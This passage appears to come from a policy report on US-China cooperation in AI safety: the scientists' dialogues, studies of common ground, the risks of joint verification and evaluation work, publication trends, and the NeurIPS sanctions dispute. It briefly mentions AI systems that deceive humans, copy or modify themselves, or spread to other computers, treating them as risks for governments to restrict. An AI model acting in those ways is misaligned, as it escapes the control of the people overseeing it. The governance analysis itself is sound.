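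| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Bengio, Yao, Hinton; Mary Robinson, former president of Ireland | International emergency agreements; safety guarantees from developers; research on verification |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Hinton, Yao, Bengio; Sam Bowman of Anthropic | Tests and monitoring before and after release; red lines that outsiders can verify; systems designed to be safe from the start |
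| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang Ya-Qin | Tests and delayed release for models with advanced hacking abilities; limits on dangerous biological knowledge; sharing of information about threats |

The Venice statement came closest to describing how governments could enforce such rules. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* explains that developers would have to show their own national authorities that their systems would not cross the red lines. Countries could then bar companies that broke global standards from their markets. This would give a Chinese or American company a commercial reason to comply, but both governments would first have to accept a common standard.

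The London meeting concentrated on criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors, and treated loss of control as a later danger. The English text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) predicts that people with few resources will get some state-level hacking abilities within a year. It says the United States and China have "a particular responsibility" for coordination. Threats from non-state actors are easier for the two governments to discuss than most subjects, because neither has to accuse the other of anything.

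Most of the London demands don't require the two countries to work together. The statement asks each leading AI country to build its own capacity to test models for hacking and biological dangers. But it also asks countries to share information about threats and to coordinate on screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody can buy the parts of a dangerous pathogen from a commercial supplier.

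One demand was that governments and developers agree, in a legally binding form, on when a model's abilities should trigger tests and a delay. The signatories thought this especially important for open-weight models because nobody can recall one after release. It would burden China more than the United States, because China's leading labs publish their weights. Yao and Zhang signed anyway, which is fairly good evidence that they mean what they say about the danger, though it shows little about what Beijing would accept.

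Other unofficial dialogues deal with military questions and publish less. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run one on AI and national security since 2019. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, has been a leading participant. The group has spent some of its time on a glossary of AI terms. The work is slow but useful, since two militaries can't agree to limit autonomous weapons if they mean different things by "autonomous".

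### Have the meetings changed policy?

The direct evidence is thin. The organisers report that officials liked what they heard in Beijing, and that the scientists met senior officials again after the Shanghai meeting. But officials can easily be polite about a statement that doesn't bind them.

Similar wording in the scientists' statements and in policy doesn't show who influenced whom. In a 2024 technical standard, a Chinese standards committee told AI companies to be careful with models able to deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves, according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024). That is close to the list of red lines from Beijing, but the committee issued its requirements in February, the month before the Beijing meeting. The first dialogue could have influenced them, or the same Chinese experts may have been giving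 the same advice in several places.

Expert and government discussions matched closely again in 2026. The London meeting took place in April, and in May Bessent said the two governments would discuss keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. The scientists and the politicians were probably both reacting to Mythos, the hacking-capable model Anthropic had unveiled in April.

The dialogues have probably influenced Beijing more than Washington, if they have influenced either. None of the five meetings took place in the United States, and the organisers' accounts of the first four mention no briefing of senior American officials. Two signatories of the Shanghai statement work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank that runs safety tests on Chinese models and has organised voluntary safety commitments by Chinese companies. Someone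 who helps run those tests can use what they heard at a dialogue without needing a minister's approval.

The governments have agreed to much less than the scientists wanted. Neither side agreed to slow anything down at the September 2026 summit (SCSP, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026). That month, China's foreign ministry dismissed an American proposal for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering", and Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China.

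Beijing was more willing to acknowledge the danger in words. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and announced that Chinese authorities had released a third version of their AI safety framework, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese leaders' statements, includes one about making sure humanity can "press the stop button at critical moments". The scientists at Ditchley Park had asked for much the same thing, along with rules to guarantee it.

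The dialogues have continued through new chip controls, tariff disputes and the change from Biden to Trump, while the official talks had a long gap. Their five statements are published, but there is no public evidence that any particular decision in Washington or Beijing would have been different without them.

### Two studies of common ground

Two studies have looked for topics that American and Chinese experts could usefully discuss. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 documents, 30 from China and 14 from the United States. These are government policies and standards, draft laws, company white papers and the reports that accompany new models. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to see what governments and companies tell people at home.

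They read the documents in the original languages and marked 430 passages, using a list of risks and governance methods adapted from a Georgetown University database. Then they graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak. Two researchers graded each case separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

They found strong overlap on four topics. Documents from both countries say that people should have information about the AI systems they use, that systems should work reliably, that AI can help with safety (for instance by spotting cyberattacks), and that governments should bring companies, experts and others together. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and most kinds of testing. It was weak on privacy, legal liability, and controls over inputs such as data and computing power.

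The agreement is therefore strongest on ordinary product safety and weaker on extreme risks. Both countries want developers to test models, for example, but for different things. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for measuring how much a model would add to someone's ability to build a weapon, beyond what the internet already offers. CAICT's test classed hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model could pass the Chinese kind of test by refusing to discuss poisons and still help a chemist with a series of steps that each look harmless.

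Trump's repeal of Biden's order has made the American half of the comparison dated, because 161 of the 189 American passages came from executive-branch documents, above all that order. But one of the study's main recommendations is still relevant. Siddiqui and colleagues suggested that the governments discuss keeping advanced AI away from non-state actors, and Bessent put that on his agenda a year later. They also wanted to limit talks on technical standards to commercial safety, and suggested that a long-standing legal dialogue between Yale Law School and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences compare how each country registers powerful models.

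Wasil and Durgin instead asked whether experts in the two countries describe the most extreme risks in similar ways. They collected public statements by officials, senior academics and people at leading AI companies. For China, they first searched for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level ability), then used the results to choose further search terms, such as "existential risk".

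The statements have a lot in common. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default be catastrophic. Zhang Ya-Qin compared AI to nuclear technology and suggested that humanity might have been better off not discovering uranium. American experts told Congress about similar dangers. The clearest difference was that Chinese documents also treated political content as a security risk.

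This method can show that some people in both countries are worried, but not how common they are. Wasil and Durgin included only statements that acknowledged the risks, and they say their search was neither systematic nor comprehensive. They describe the Chinese scholars who fear for human survival as an influential minority.

Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, argues in *China is scared of AI* that existential risk is not central to Chinese policymaking. Officials worry more about deepfakes of political leaders, harm to children and social unrest. Chinese companies also seem to see little reason to slow down now, because they are short of computing power and think that runaway self-improvement is a long way off. But Chan also sees limited signs that Beijing is taking large-scale threats more seriously, starting with cybersecurity. If he is right, the London meeting chose a better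 subject for officials than the Beijing meeting did.

Saad Siddiqui, a lead author of the document study, works for the Safe AI Forum and signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. The forum runs dialogues, so it has an interest in finding topics for them. The study does report many areas of weak overlap, but grading overlap involves judgement, and a sceptic of the dialogues might have graded more harshly.

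### Four risks of working together

Siddiqui was also a lead author of the study by Bucknall and colleagues, which asks what could go wrong when rivals share technical safety work. It names four risks:

- The work could make AI more capable everywhere, including in harmful ways.
- It could help the rival more than it helps you.
- It could expose secrets. To study how AI might attack a power grid, for example, researchers may need to know the grid's weak points.
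- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, by hiding a flaw in shared software or misusing shared computers.

The first two are easy to confuse. A discovery that improves American and Chinese models equally would worry someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast, but it would not change who is ahead. Washington worries most about a discovery that American labs had already made privately, because it would help only the Chinese labs.

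The researchers applied these risks to verification and three other kinds of work. Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as rules for reporting accidents. Infrastructure means the software and computers that safety researchers use. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. The ratings were as follows:

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Chance to do harm |
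|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification is fairly safe because it confirms what one side has already told the other. If a developer says that a data centre holds 10,000 chips, the inspector checks only that number. The two sides can therefore agree in advance on what they will reveal. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over each other's territory with only approved sensors of a fixed resolution, so a government knew beforehand how much detail the photographs would show.

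Protocols are safer still because they mostly record what both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's systems. A common definition of an AI incident falls into this category. Bucknall and colleagues say a reporting standard would have to specify which incidents count, what information to share and who should receive it. The governments have published none of these details for their AI incident channel, so scientists from both countries could usefully draft them for the governments at little risk.

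Protocols do have a political problem, because governments and companies use technical standards to help their own industries. The study mentions China's conduct at the International Telecommunication Union, though it treats such abuse as the exception. A standard that required long tests before any open-weight release would hurt Moonshot much more than Anthropic. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to oppose it, even though scientists could write it without revealing secrets.

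Infrastructure is riskier because a computing cluster built for safety research can also train a more powerful model. Some shared infrastructure is fairly harmless, such as the software that British and Singaporean bodies have released for running tests. Sharing evaluations is also risky, because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model to find out whether it is dangerous, and their techniques can be useful to developers. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products.

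These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and none is higher than moderate. A national security official might well rate some of the projects higher. The study also doesn't assess benefits, so a low rating doesn't show that a project is worth doing. For example, the two countries could write a protocol that carried little risk but was too vague to help anyone.

### Two examples

The ratings cover broad areas, and the risk of a particular project can be much higher or lower.

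Suppose the two countries agreed that developers must declare any training run that uses more than 10^26 calculations, the level at which Biden's order required companies to report. American and Chinese researchers then build a method for checking the declarations. The total for a training run is roughly:

number of chips × calculations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

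A cluster of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 calculations per second, does about 3 × 10^25 calculations if it runs at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days. That total is below the limit. With 50,000 chips, the total is about 1.6 × 10^26, and the developer has to declare it. The method therefore needs trustworthy evidence of how many chips ran, for how long, and at what fraction of their top speed.

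Counting calculations doesn't improve a model, so this project would hardly advance AI. It could help a rival a little, because detailed records would show how efficiently an American lab uses its chips. The designers could prevent that by having the method report only whether the run crossed the limit.

Secrets are a bigger problem, because inspectors who walk through a data centre can see its security systems and may learn about weaknesses in its hardware. Some researchers have proposed devices that would reduce this risk by working without detailed knowledge of the chips, but the technology is at an early stage. One side could still build in a hidden flaw that lets it fake its own results, then train a model far over the limit while the other side believed it was complying.

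A joint test for biological weapons knowledge looks much worse. American and Chinese biologists would write questions about the difficult steps in making a pathogen more dangerous, put them to models from both countries, and compare the answers with those of human experts.

The test would not directly make AI more capable, but anyone who wanted a more dangerous model could use it to measure progress. The partners would also have to share their techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, which could help whichever side was worse at it. The most serious problem is the secrets the test would involve. Writing good questions requires knowing which steps stop would-be attackers, and a list of those steps is useful to someone planning a weapon. If the partners also gave each other access to models without the usual safeguards, a dishonest participant could copy the answers.

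The general rating for evaluations, moderate at worst, is too low for this project. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that tests in sensitive areas risk passing on specialist knowledge, and they suggest that rivals work on other subjects, such as false or biased answers.

The two countries could get some of the benefit more safely if each wrote and ran its own secret test, as the London statement recommends, and they agreed only on the procedure. They might settle, for example, how many experts to compare a model with and what result should delay a release. But neither side could be sure that the other had reported its results honestly. Early experiments with secure computing suggest that an evaluator could eventually test someone else's model without revealing the questions. Verification research would therefore help with biological tests too, without anyone having to share sensitive biological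 knowledge.

### Useful safety methods and hidden flaws

Opponents of joint research can object that safety methods, such as training on human feedback, often make models more capable too. Safety work can also make a system fit for uses that were previously too risky. A general who won't rely on a model that fails one time in 20 may value a method that cuts failures to one in 2,000 more than a more capable model.

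This objection is strongest for reliability, which Siddiqui and colleagues found to be one of the topics on which the two countries agree most. The American standards agency NIST defines reliability as a system's ability to perform as required without failure, which any army would also want in a weapon. Agreement on a goal is therefore a poor guide to whether rivals should share the methods for reaching it. The two countries could more safely agree on how to measure the reliability of commercial products, while each does its own engineering.

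But the objection does not apply equally to all safety research. Measuring how much computation a rival uses or agreeing on a definition of an AI accident does not make the rival's models work better. A leader may also want a rival to have some safety methods, as the United States did when it shared nuclear locks with the Soviet Union. If a Chinese company found a way to stop its AI agents from copying themselves onto other people's computers, American computers would be safer too.

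Hidden flaws are a separate danger, and they matter most in verification because a government may stake its security on the result. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the partners could develop the tools in the open, publish the code and pay outsiders who find mistakes. Rivalry would help, because each country's experts would search hard for anything that let the other country cheat.

This works well for software but less well for hardware. Anyone can read published code, but a chip may differ from its published design, and few people have the equipment to check. Each side would probably want to make or inspect its own devices. An intelligence agency that found a flaw might also value being able to cheat more than any reward for reporting it, so the other side's experts would have to search well enough to find it too.

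Even with these problems, a jointly built verification tool might be better than two separate ones. If American researchers designed a method alone, Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect a trap, and a method that only one side trusts can't support an agreement. Bucknall and colleagues add that a trusted agreement would probably require verifying every layer of equipment and procedures, and that working together from the lowest layers up could help.

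### Joint projects in 2025 and 2026

The best-known joint projects are written assessments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi alongside Russell and other Western researchers. The Carnegie Endowment calls it the largest global collaboration on AI safety to date (Singer and Munga, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). China was among the report's backers, according to the newsletter *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026). American scientists took part without their government's backing, one advantage of work that doesn't need official permission.

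Scientists from many countries also met in Singapore in 2025 to agree on which safety problems most need research. The result, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, divides the field into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. Zeng was among the Chinese contributors.

The scientists met again on 18 and 19 May 2026 and produced a second edition. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists 14 steering committee members, five from Chinese organisations and four from American ones. The committee included Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Bengio and Russell, who founded the International Dialogues. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, was also a member, as was Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading American AI companies. All of them took part as individuals.

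These projects count as collaboration because the participants wrote the documents together, and outsiders can read and criticise the results. They are also about the safest collaboration available. Bucknall and colleagues class reviews of existing research as protocol work, their lowest-risk area, because the scientists mostly summarise others' published work. A list of priorities can direct money and attention towards verification, but someone still has to build the verification tools.

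Yao, Bengio, Russell and Zhang appear repeatedly in the dialogues, the safety report and the Singapore documents. They know and trust each other, which probably explains why the work has survived so much political trouble. But four documents show less agreement when the same few people sign them all. Several of these scientists are also near the end of their careers, so younger researchers will need to continue the work. In March 2026 the Safe AI Forum took a delegation to Tsinghua's College of AI for a joint safety seminar, Tsinghua IIIS reported.

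## Joint research by American and Chinese scientists

Safety projects are a small part of the research American and Chinese scientists do together. In about a decade they wrote more than 46,000 joint AI papers, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). Both governments have been making such collaboration harder.

### Is joint research shrinking?

The reporter Will Knight counted the joint papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, for WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* (January 2026). In 2025, 141 of 5,290 papers had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024. The number of joint papers rose by 5 percent, but their share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent because the conference grew by 18 percent. Keeping the 2024 share would have taken about 158 joint papers, and a shortfall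 of 17 could easily be chance, so these two years show only rough stability.

The longer record looks worse. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 in the Web of Science, a large database of academic papers. They counted the papers and also mapped them as a network, in which joint papers connect countries to one another. They divide the period into four phases:

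1. From 2000 to 2009, Western countries led a network with one centre.
2. From 2010 to 2016, China rose and became a second centre.
3. From 2017 to 2021, collaboration reached its peak even as political tension grew.
4. Since 2022, the network has been splitting in two.

Marina Zhang told The Wire China that the AI partnership between the United States and China peaked in 2019. China now publishes the most papers, but the United States still has more influence on the structure of the network.

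Other studies disagree about the trend, mostly because they count different things. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has figures for AI alone. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, which defends scientific exchange with China, uses figures for all of science. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the more security-minded Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), covers 74 technologies that matter to governments. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) compares the number of joint AI papers with the number expected if countries chose partners at random.

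| Source | Papers counted | Trend in US-China joint papers |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI, 2020 to 2021 | Up about 3 percent |
| Quincy Institute | All sciences, 2017 to 2022 | Down from about 55,000 to 45,000 a year |
| ASPI | 74 technologies, 2005 to 2024 | Rose until 2019, then fell |
| Gallo and colleagues | AI, 2000 to 2021 | Number up, but further and further below the expected level |

The studies disagree partly because they cover different subjects. Joint papers across all sciences fell by 5 percent in 2021, while joint AI papers were still increasing. Researchers also have no agreed definition of an AI paper, and different search terms return very different sets of papers. The Quincy Institute found that joint papers on "advanced neural network applications" fell by 54 percent over ten years, which is hard to reconcile with ETO's figures for AI as a whole. But that category is narrow,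 and some of that work may now appear under other labels.

Adjusting for size makes a bigger difference. ASPI measures the intensity of collaboration, which is roughly:

intensity = joint papers ÷ √(US papers × Chinese papers)

Suppose each country publishes 1,000 papers a year and 100 of them are joint. The intensity of collaboration is 10 percent. If China's output then quadruples and nothing else changes, the intensity drops to 5 percent, even though nobody has ended a partnership. On this measure, US-China collaboration is falling back toward its 2005 level. Joint work matters less to each country than it did, but the fall doesn't show that scientists are avoiding each other.

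Gallo and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from a similar adjustment. For each year, they calculated how many joint papers two countries would write if each kept its total number of collaborations but spread them at random. The United States and China have fallen further below that number since the 2000s, which the researchers take as a sign that the two countries are holding back from working together. But the gap opened long before the political trouble started, and a similar gap has been growing between most of the other big producers of AI research. A country with many scientists can find good colleagues at home, which probably explains much of the gap.

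Dual affiliations distort all these counts. A Beijing professor who also has a post at an American university can make a paper "joint" even if all his co-authors work at his Beijing university. Knight's script searched the author fields for the names of institutions, so it could not distinguish such a paper from one written by scientists in both countries. Conversely, if a scientist stops listing a Chinese post because it attracts investigators, the count falls even though he still works with the same people.

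A journal paper may appear years after the work began, so a drop in joint papers in 2019 may reflect decisions made in 2017. Papers appearing today may likewise come from projects that nobody would start now. AI conference papers usually come out faster, so NeurIPS is a better guide to current collaboration, though it covers a small part of the field.

Joint AI research appears to remain large but to have stopped keeping up with the growth of the field. American and Chinese scientists also use each other's work without co-writing papers. Knight found the transformer, the Google design behind most language models, in 292 NeurIPS papers with Chinese authors. Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, appeared in 63 papers with American authors.

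### American investigations, visas and funding rules

The US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage. Only a small share of the resulting cases included espionage charges, and many concerned researchers who had not told the government about Chinese posts or income while receiving federal grants. In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022) wrote that the programme had found very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets reaching China. As editor of the *Science* journals, he speaks for the scientists under suspicion, but the department ended the programme the same year.

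The agencies that fund research ran their own investigations. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of American medical research, wrote to universities in August 2018 about undisclosed foreign support. By July 2021 it had investigated at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and about 90 percent of the cases involved China. The National Science Foundation, which funds most other fields, suspended 24 grants and ended 16 more between 2019 and October 2023, according to The Daily Northwestern (2025).

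*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) measured how the NIH investigations affected research. It compared about 35,000 senior life scientists in the United States who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 to about 78,000 who had worked with scientists in other countries but not in China. A pandemic or a change in citation habits should affect both groups, so a gap that opens between them after 2018 probably comes from the investigations.

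The scientists with Chinese partners published about 2 percent fewer papers than expected from the comparison, and citations to their papers fell by about 10 percent. The decline began in 2019, so Covid can't explain all of it. In interviews, 12 scientists described lost funding, fewer students and colleagues from China, and a reluctance to start new projects with Chinese institutions. New projects take years to produce papers, so the eventual loss may be larger.

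These figures are often the best available evidence on the China Initiative, but they don't isolate its effect, because the two programmes began within three months of each other and targeted similar people. The study also covers medicine and biology, where the NIH has far more power than it does over AI.

Fear affects many researchers whom investigators never contact. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 survey in which 16 percent of scientists at leading American universities who had recently done research involving China had cut short or suspended a collaboration there. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university.

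Visa rules reduce joint work more slowly, because many partnerships start when a student and a supervisor share a laboratory. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to some Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. In 2025 the State Department threatened to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, according to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*. One professor at a leading public university told The Wire China that he now sees hardly any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

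The official framework for joint science has also become narrower. The two governments signed a science and technology agreement in 1979, let it lapse in August 2024 and renewed it that December for five years. *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024) reports that the new version covers only basic research. It excludes critical and emerging technologies, and The Watch's *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats* lists AI among them. American and Chinese scientists can still write AI papers together, but the agreement's new rules on sharing data and settling disputes won't help them, and they have no official framework to cite if someone questions the project.

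Congress nearly went much further in September 2025, when the House of Representatives passed the SAFE Research Act as part of its annual defence bill. The act would have denied federal research money to scientists who collaborated with institutions it classed as hostile. It counted research agreements, study-abroad programmes and conference participation over the previous five years as collaboration, according to the University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA Conference Bill Is Released* (2025). Scientists could have avoided the penalty by ending such ties within 90 days of the act's passage.

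University associations objected to the act's "enormously broad definitions", the American Institute of Physics reported. According to BioCentury (2025), the act would have barred studies such as one by the US National Cancer Institute and Chinese universities that used data from 8,575 tumours to look for new treatment targets.

The final defence bill that December left out the act but kept a narrower rule that discourages the Defense Department from funding basic research with certain Chinese and Russian institutions. The department can grant exceptions case by case, and Congress extended the rule for only one year, AIP reported.

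### Chinese controls on travel and data

For years Beijing has required some university researchers and nuclear scientists to get permission to travel abroad. In 2026 it extended these controls to leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. By September it was also telling the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives to get approval even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), which relies on anonymous sources. AI staff can still go abroad with approval, but having to seek it will probably lead them to attend fewer conferences.

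Broader rules on leaving China took effect on 15 September 2026. Article 4 lets the authorities stop Chinese citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules and this may endanger "industrial security or technological security". National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* points out that the regulation doesn't specify when someone counts as a danger or how long a ban would last.

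The Chinese lawyers Song and Guan (2026) explain in *841 号令深度解读* that the rules do not create a general requirement for permission to leave. China's internet regulator also said that the measures target illegal activity, not ordinary travellers. But officials can keep a ban secret from the person it affects if disclosure might harm national security or a criminal investigation. In ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026), Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, warns that officials define national security so broadly that people could easily lose even the rules' basic protections.

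This uncertainty probably affects joint research more than the number of bans does. A scientist in Hangzhou who sends unpublished code to a co-author in Boston can't easily tell whether an official will later call it an export of technology. He may decide to work with someone in Shanghai instead.

According to a second paper from the Quincy Institute, China's strict data rules and political oversight also make foreign researchers hesitant to commit to work there. The data rules are a particular problem in AI, where a partner who can't see the training data often can't check the result. Some Chinese researchers choose to avoid American partners because they think such ties could damage their careers. A March 2026 dispute over sanctions at NeurIPS added to that worry.

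American policy fits the timing of the fall in joint work since 2019 much better than the newest Chinese controls do. Those controls came too late to explain the fall, and their effect won't appear in publication data for some time. But joint work might not recover even if the United States relaxed its rules, because the Chinese government now has its own reasons to keep researchers at home.

### Does openness mainly help China?

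American restrictions rest on an old assumption that the United States has the knowledge and China wants it. This used to be largely true. Even China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), which supports the renewed agreement, accepts that the old one probably benefited China more.

The assumption looks weaker after the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a September 2026 study by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang. They traced where 10,280 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025 had studied and where they worked. In the sample, 41 percent worked in China, up from 27 percent in 2022, and 34 percent worked in the United States, down from 46 percent.

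Most of the change comes from Chinese researchers staying at home. Ma and Yang define a researcher's origin as the country of their first degree. By that definition, 57 percent of the sample came from China, and 69 percent of those researchers worked there, up from 57 percent in 2022. Chinese-educated researchers working in China therefore made up about 39 percent of the sample, and nearly everyone in the sample who worked in China had taken their first degree there. Ma attributes the change to barriers in the United States and to a strong Chinese industry whose pay has come fairly close to Silicon Valley's, according to Infocom.

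The movement of researchers still favours the United States, which had a net gain of 2,145 in the sample, while China had a net loss of 1,729. For every American-educated researcher in China, 30 Chinese-educated researchers worked in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. Chinese graduates made up a larger share of researchers in the United States than three years earlier.

The study has limits. NeurIPS authors are good researchers but not necessarily leading ones, and the Chinese share partly reflects how many papers Chinese universities submit. Companies such as Anthropic keep much of their best work private, so the people behind the strongest models may hardly appear in the data. Many of the Chinese researchers in the United States moved there years ago, and EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* notes that the latest American visa restrictions and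 funding cuts may not show in the data yet.

Openness now seems to help each country in different ways. When the United States admits Chinese researchers, it gains more people than it loses. Both sides can learn from publishing together, because so much good work now happens in China. Sharing the unpublished methods of the leading American companies would still mainly help China, but few university papers contain such methods. Beijing's travel controls also suggest that China isn't the only country openness helps, because a government that expected to gain from every exchange would have little reason to keep its engineers at home.

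### The security case

Critics argue that joint research is risky even if China is not behind in AI. Many Chinese universities work with the military, including some that look entirely civilian. AI methods move easily from civilian to military use. For example, software that tracks cars in traffic video can also track tanks. Collaborators also share much more than they publish, such as which approaches failed and how to keep a large training run stable. China can gain this know-how legally when its students return home.

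The best-documented example of military links comes from Australia. In 2018, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported that Australian universities were doing research with the Chinese military, often with partners that appeared to be civilian universities. Australian government grants supported the work. The country's main research funder later cut its grants for projects with partners in China from A$90 million in 2019 to A$33 million in 2024.

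The American grant investigations found a different problem, which was that scientists had not disclosed a second employer. An agency that doesn't know about the second job can't judge who else may have a claim on the work. Some cases were serious enough that universities dismissed the scientist. But failing to disclose a job is not the same as passing on a secret, and the numbers don't measure what China learned.

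As an example of transferred know-how, critics can cite Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, then returned to China and co-founded Moonshot AI, the company that makes China's strongest model. Their point is that Yang did nothing wrong, so a rule against theft would not have prevented the transfer. A tighter visa policy might have, but it would also have turned away the many Chinese students who stayed in the United States.

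None of these examples shows a joint AI paper giving the Chinese military an ability it lacked. Critics can reply that any such case would probably be secret, and that a government shouldn't wait for proof when the harm would be hard to undo. These are fair reasons for caution, but they could justify almost any restriction, so they don't help much in deciding which partnerships to stop.

### The case for keeping research open

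Defenders of joint research usually argue first that it produces better work. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* makes this claim, and other studies of international science have similar findings. But these comparisons can mislead, because strong scientists find it easier to attract foreign partners. In the data that Jia and colleagues used, American life scientists with Chinese co-authors already had more than three times as many citations as those with other foreign partners. Citations of the scientists with Chinese co-authors fell when the partnerships came under pressure, which is better evidence that collaboration improves research.

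The second argument concerns talent. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) describe American strength in AI as lasting and "built on Chinese talent". An unfriendly climate puts that strength at risk. Setopati reported that many of the 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in one survey of American universities had considered leaving the country. Scientists who leave take American know-how with them, which is what the security critics want to prevent.

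Defenders also say that joint work lets Americans see what a rival is doing. The Quincy Institute argues that Chinese scientists will keep learning from published American research, while Americans lose the collaborations that gave them an early view of Chinese work. This argument is less convincing in AI than in most fields, as long as foreigners can download the leading Chinese models. But published models reveal little about what a laboratory tried and abandoned or plans to do next.

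### Which evidence separates the two cases

Aghion and colleagues studied how the American restrictions of 2018 affected Chinese researchers. They compared those who had worked closely with Americans to those who had worked closely with Europeans. Citations to the first group's work fell by about 6 percent, and it published about 9 percent fewer papers in top journals. Its members found new co-authors, but these were less accomplished on average.

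This supports the critics in one way, because the restrictions hurt Chinese research, and probably hurt it more than American research, since they affected more researchers in China. In 2018 about 146,000 Chinese researchers had American partners, while 99,000 American researchers had Chinese partners. By a rough calculation, China would have published 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 without the restrictions, instead of 60,000.

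The result also supports the defenders. A policy meant to preserve an American lead made Chinese research somewhat worse for a while and damaged American research too, but Chinese science kept growing along the same upward path. The policy might still be worthwhile in a field where a small delay matters a great deal, as some people think it does in AI. But neither study measures AI separately, and citations are a poor measure of military value.

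Neither study could detect know-how that the restrictions kept from leaking, which is what critics of joint research care about most. So there is no estimate of either the benefit of the critics' policy or the risk that defenders of joint research are accepting. Finding out what each side actually learned would take a careful review of past projects, including ones with military-linked universities, because better citation data won't show it.

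For now, the evidence favours narrow limits over broad ones. The documented military links involve particular institutions, and a funder can refuse to support work with those. The losses that Jia and colleagues measured affected scientists at most institutions and every career stage, including many whom nobody had accused of anything. The Defense Department's rule on listed institutions is narrow, while the SAFE Research Act was broad enough that it would have penalised scientists for taking part in certain conferences.

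## Shutting Chinese researchers out of conferences

Congress dropped the SAFE Research Act in December 2025. Three months later, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) announced its own ban on papers from sanctioned institutions, including dozens in China. It withdrew most of the ban within four days and apologised, but some of the Chinese response stayed in place.

### Four days in March 2026

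On 23 March NeurIPS published its handbook for authors. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an analysis for AI practitioners, reproduces the disputed passage. The passage said that American law bars the NeurIPS Foundation, a California non-profit, from providing "services" to people representing sanctioned institutions, and that services include peer review, editing and publishing. NeurIPS would therefore reject their papers. The handbook linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that enforces sanctions.

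The tool searches several lists at once, and the handbook did not explain that these lists have different legal effects. The Wire China reports that the database includes the Chinese AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, and that the ban seemed to cover listed companies' collaborators too. Reuters reports that the ban also affected Huawei, a past sponsor of the conference.

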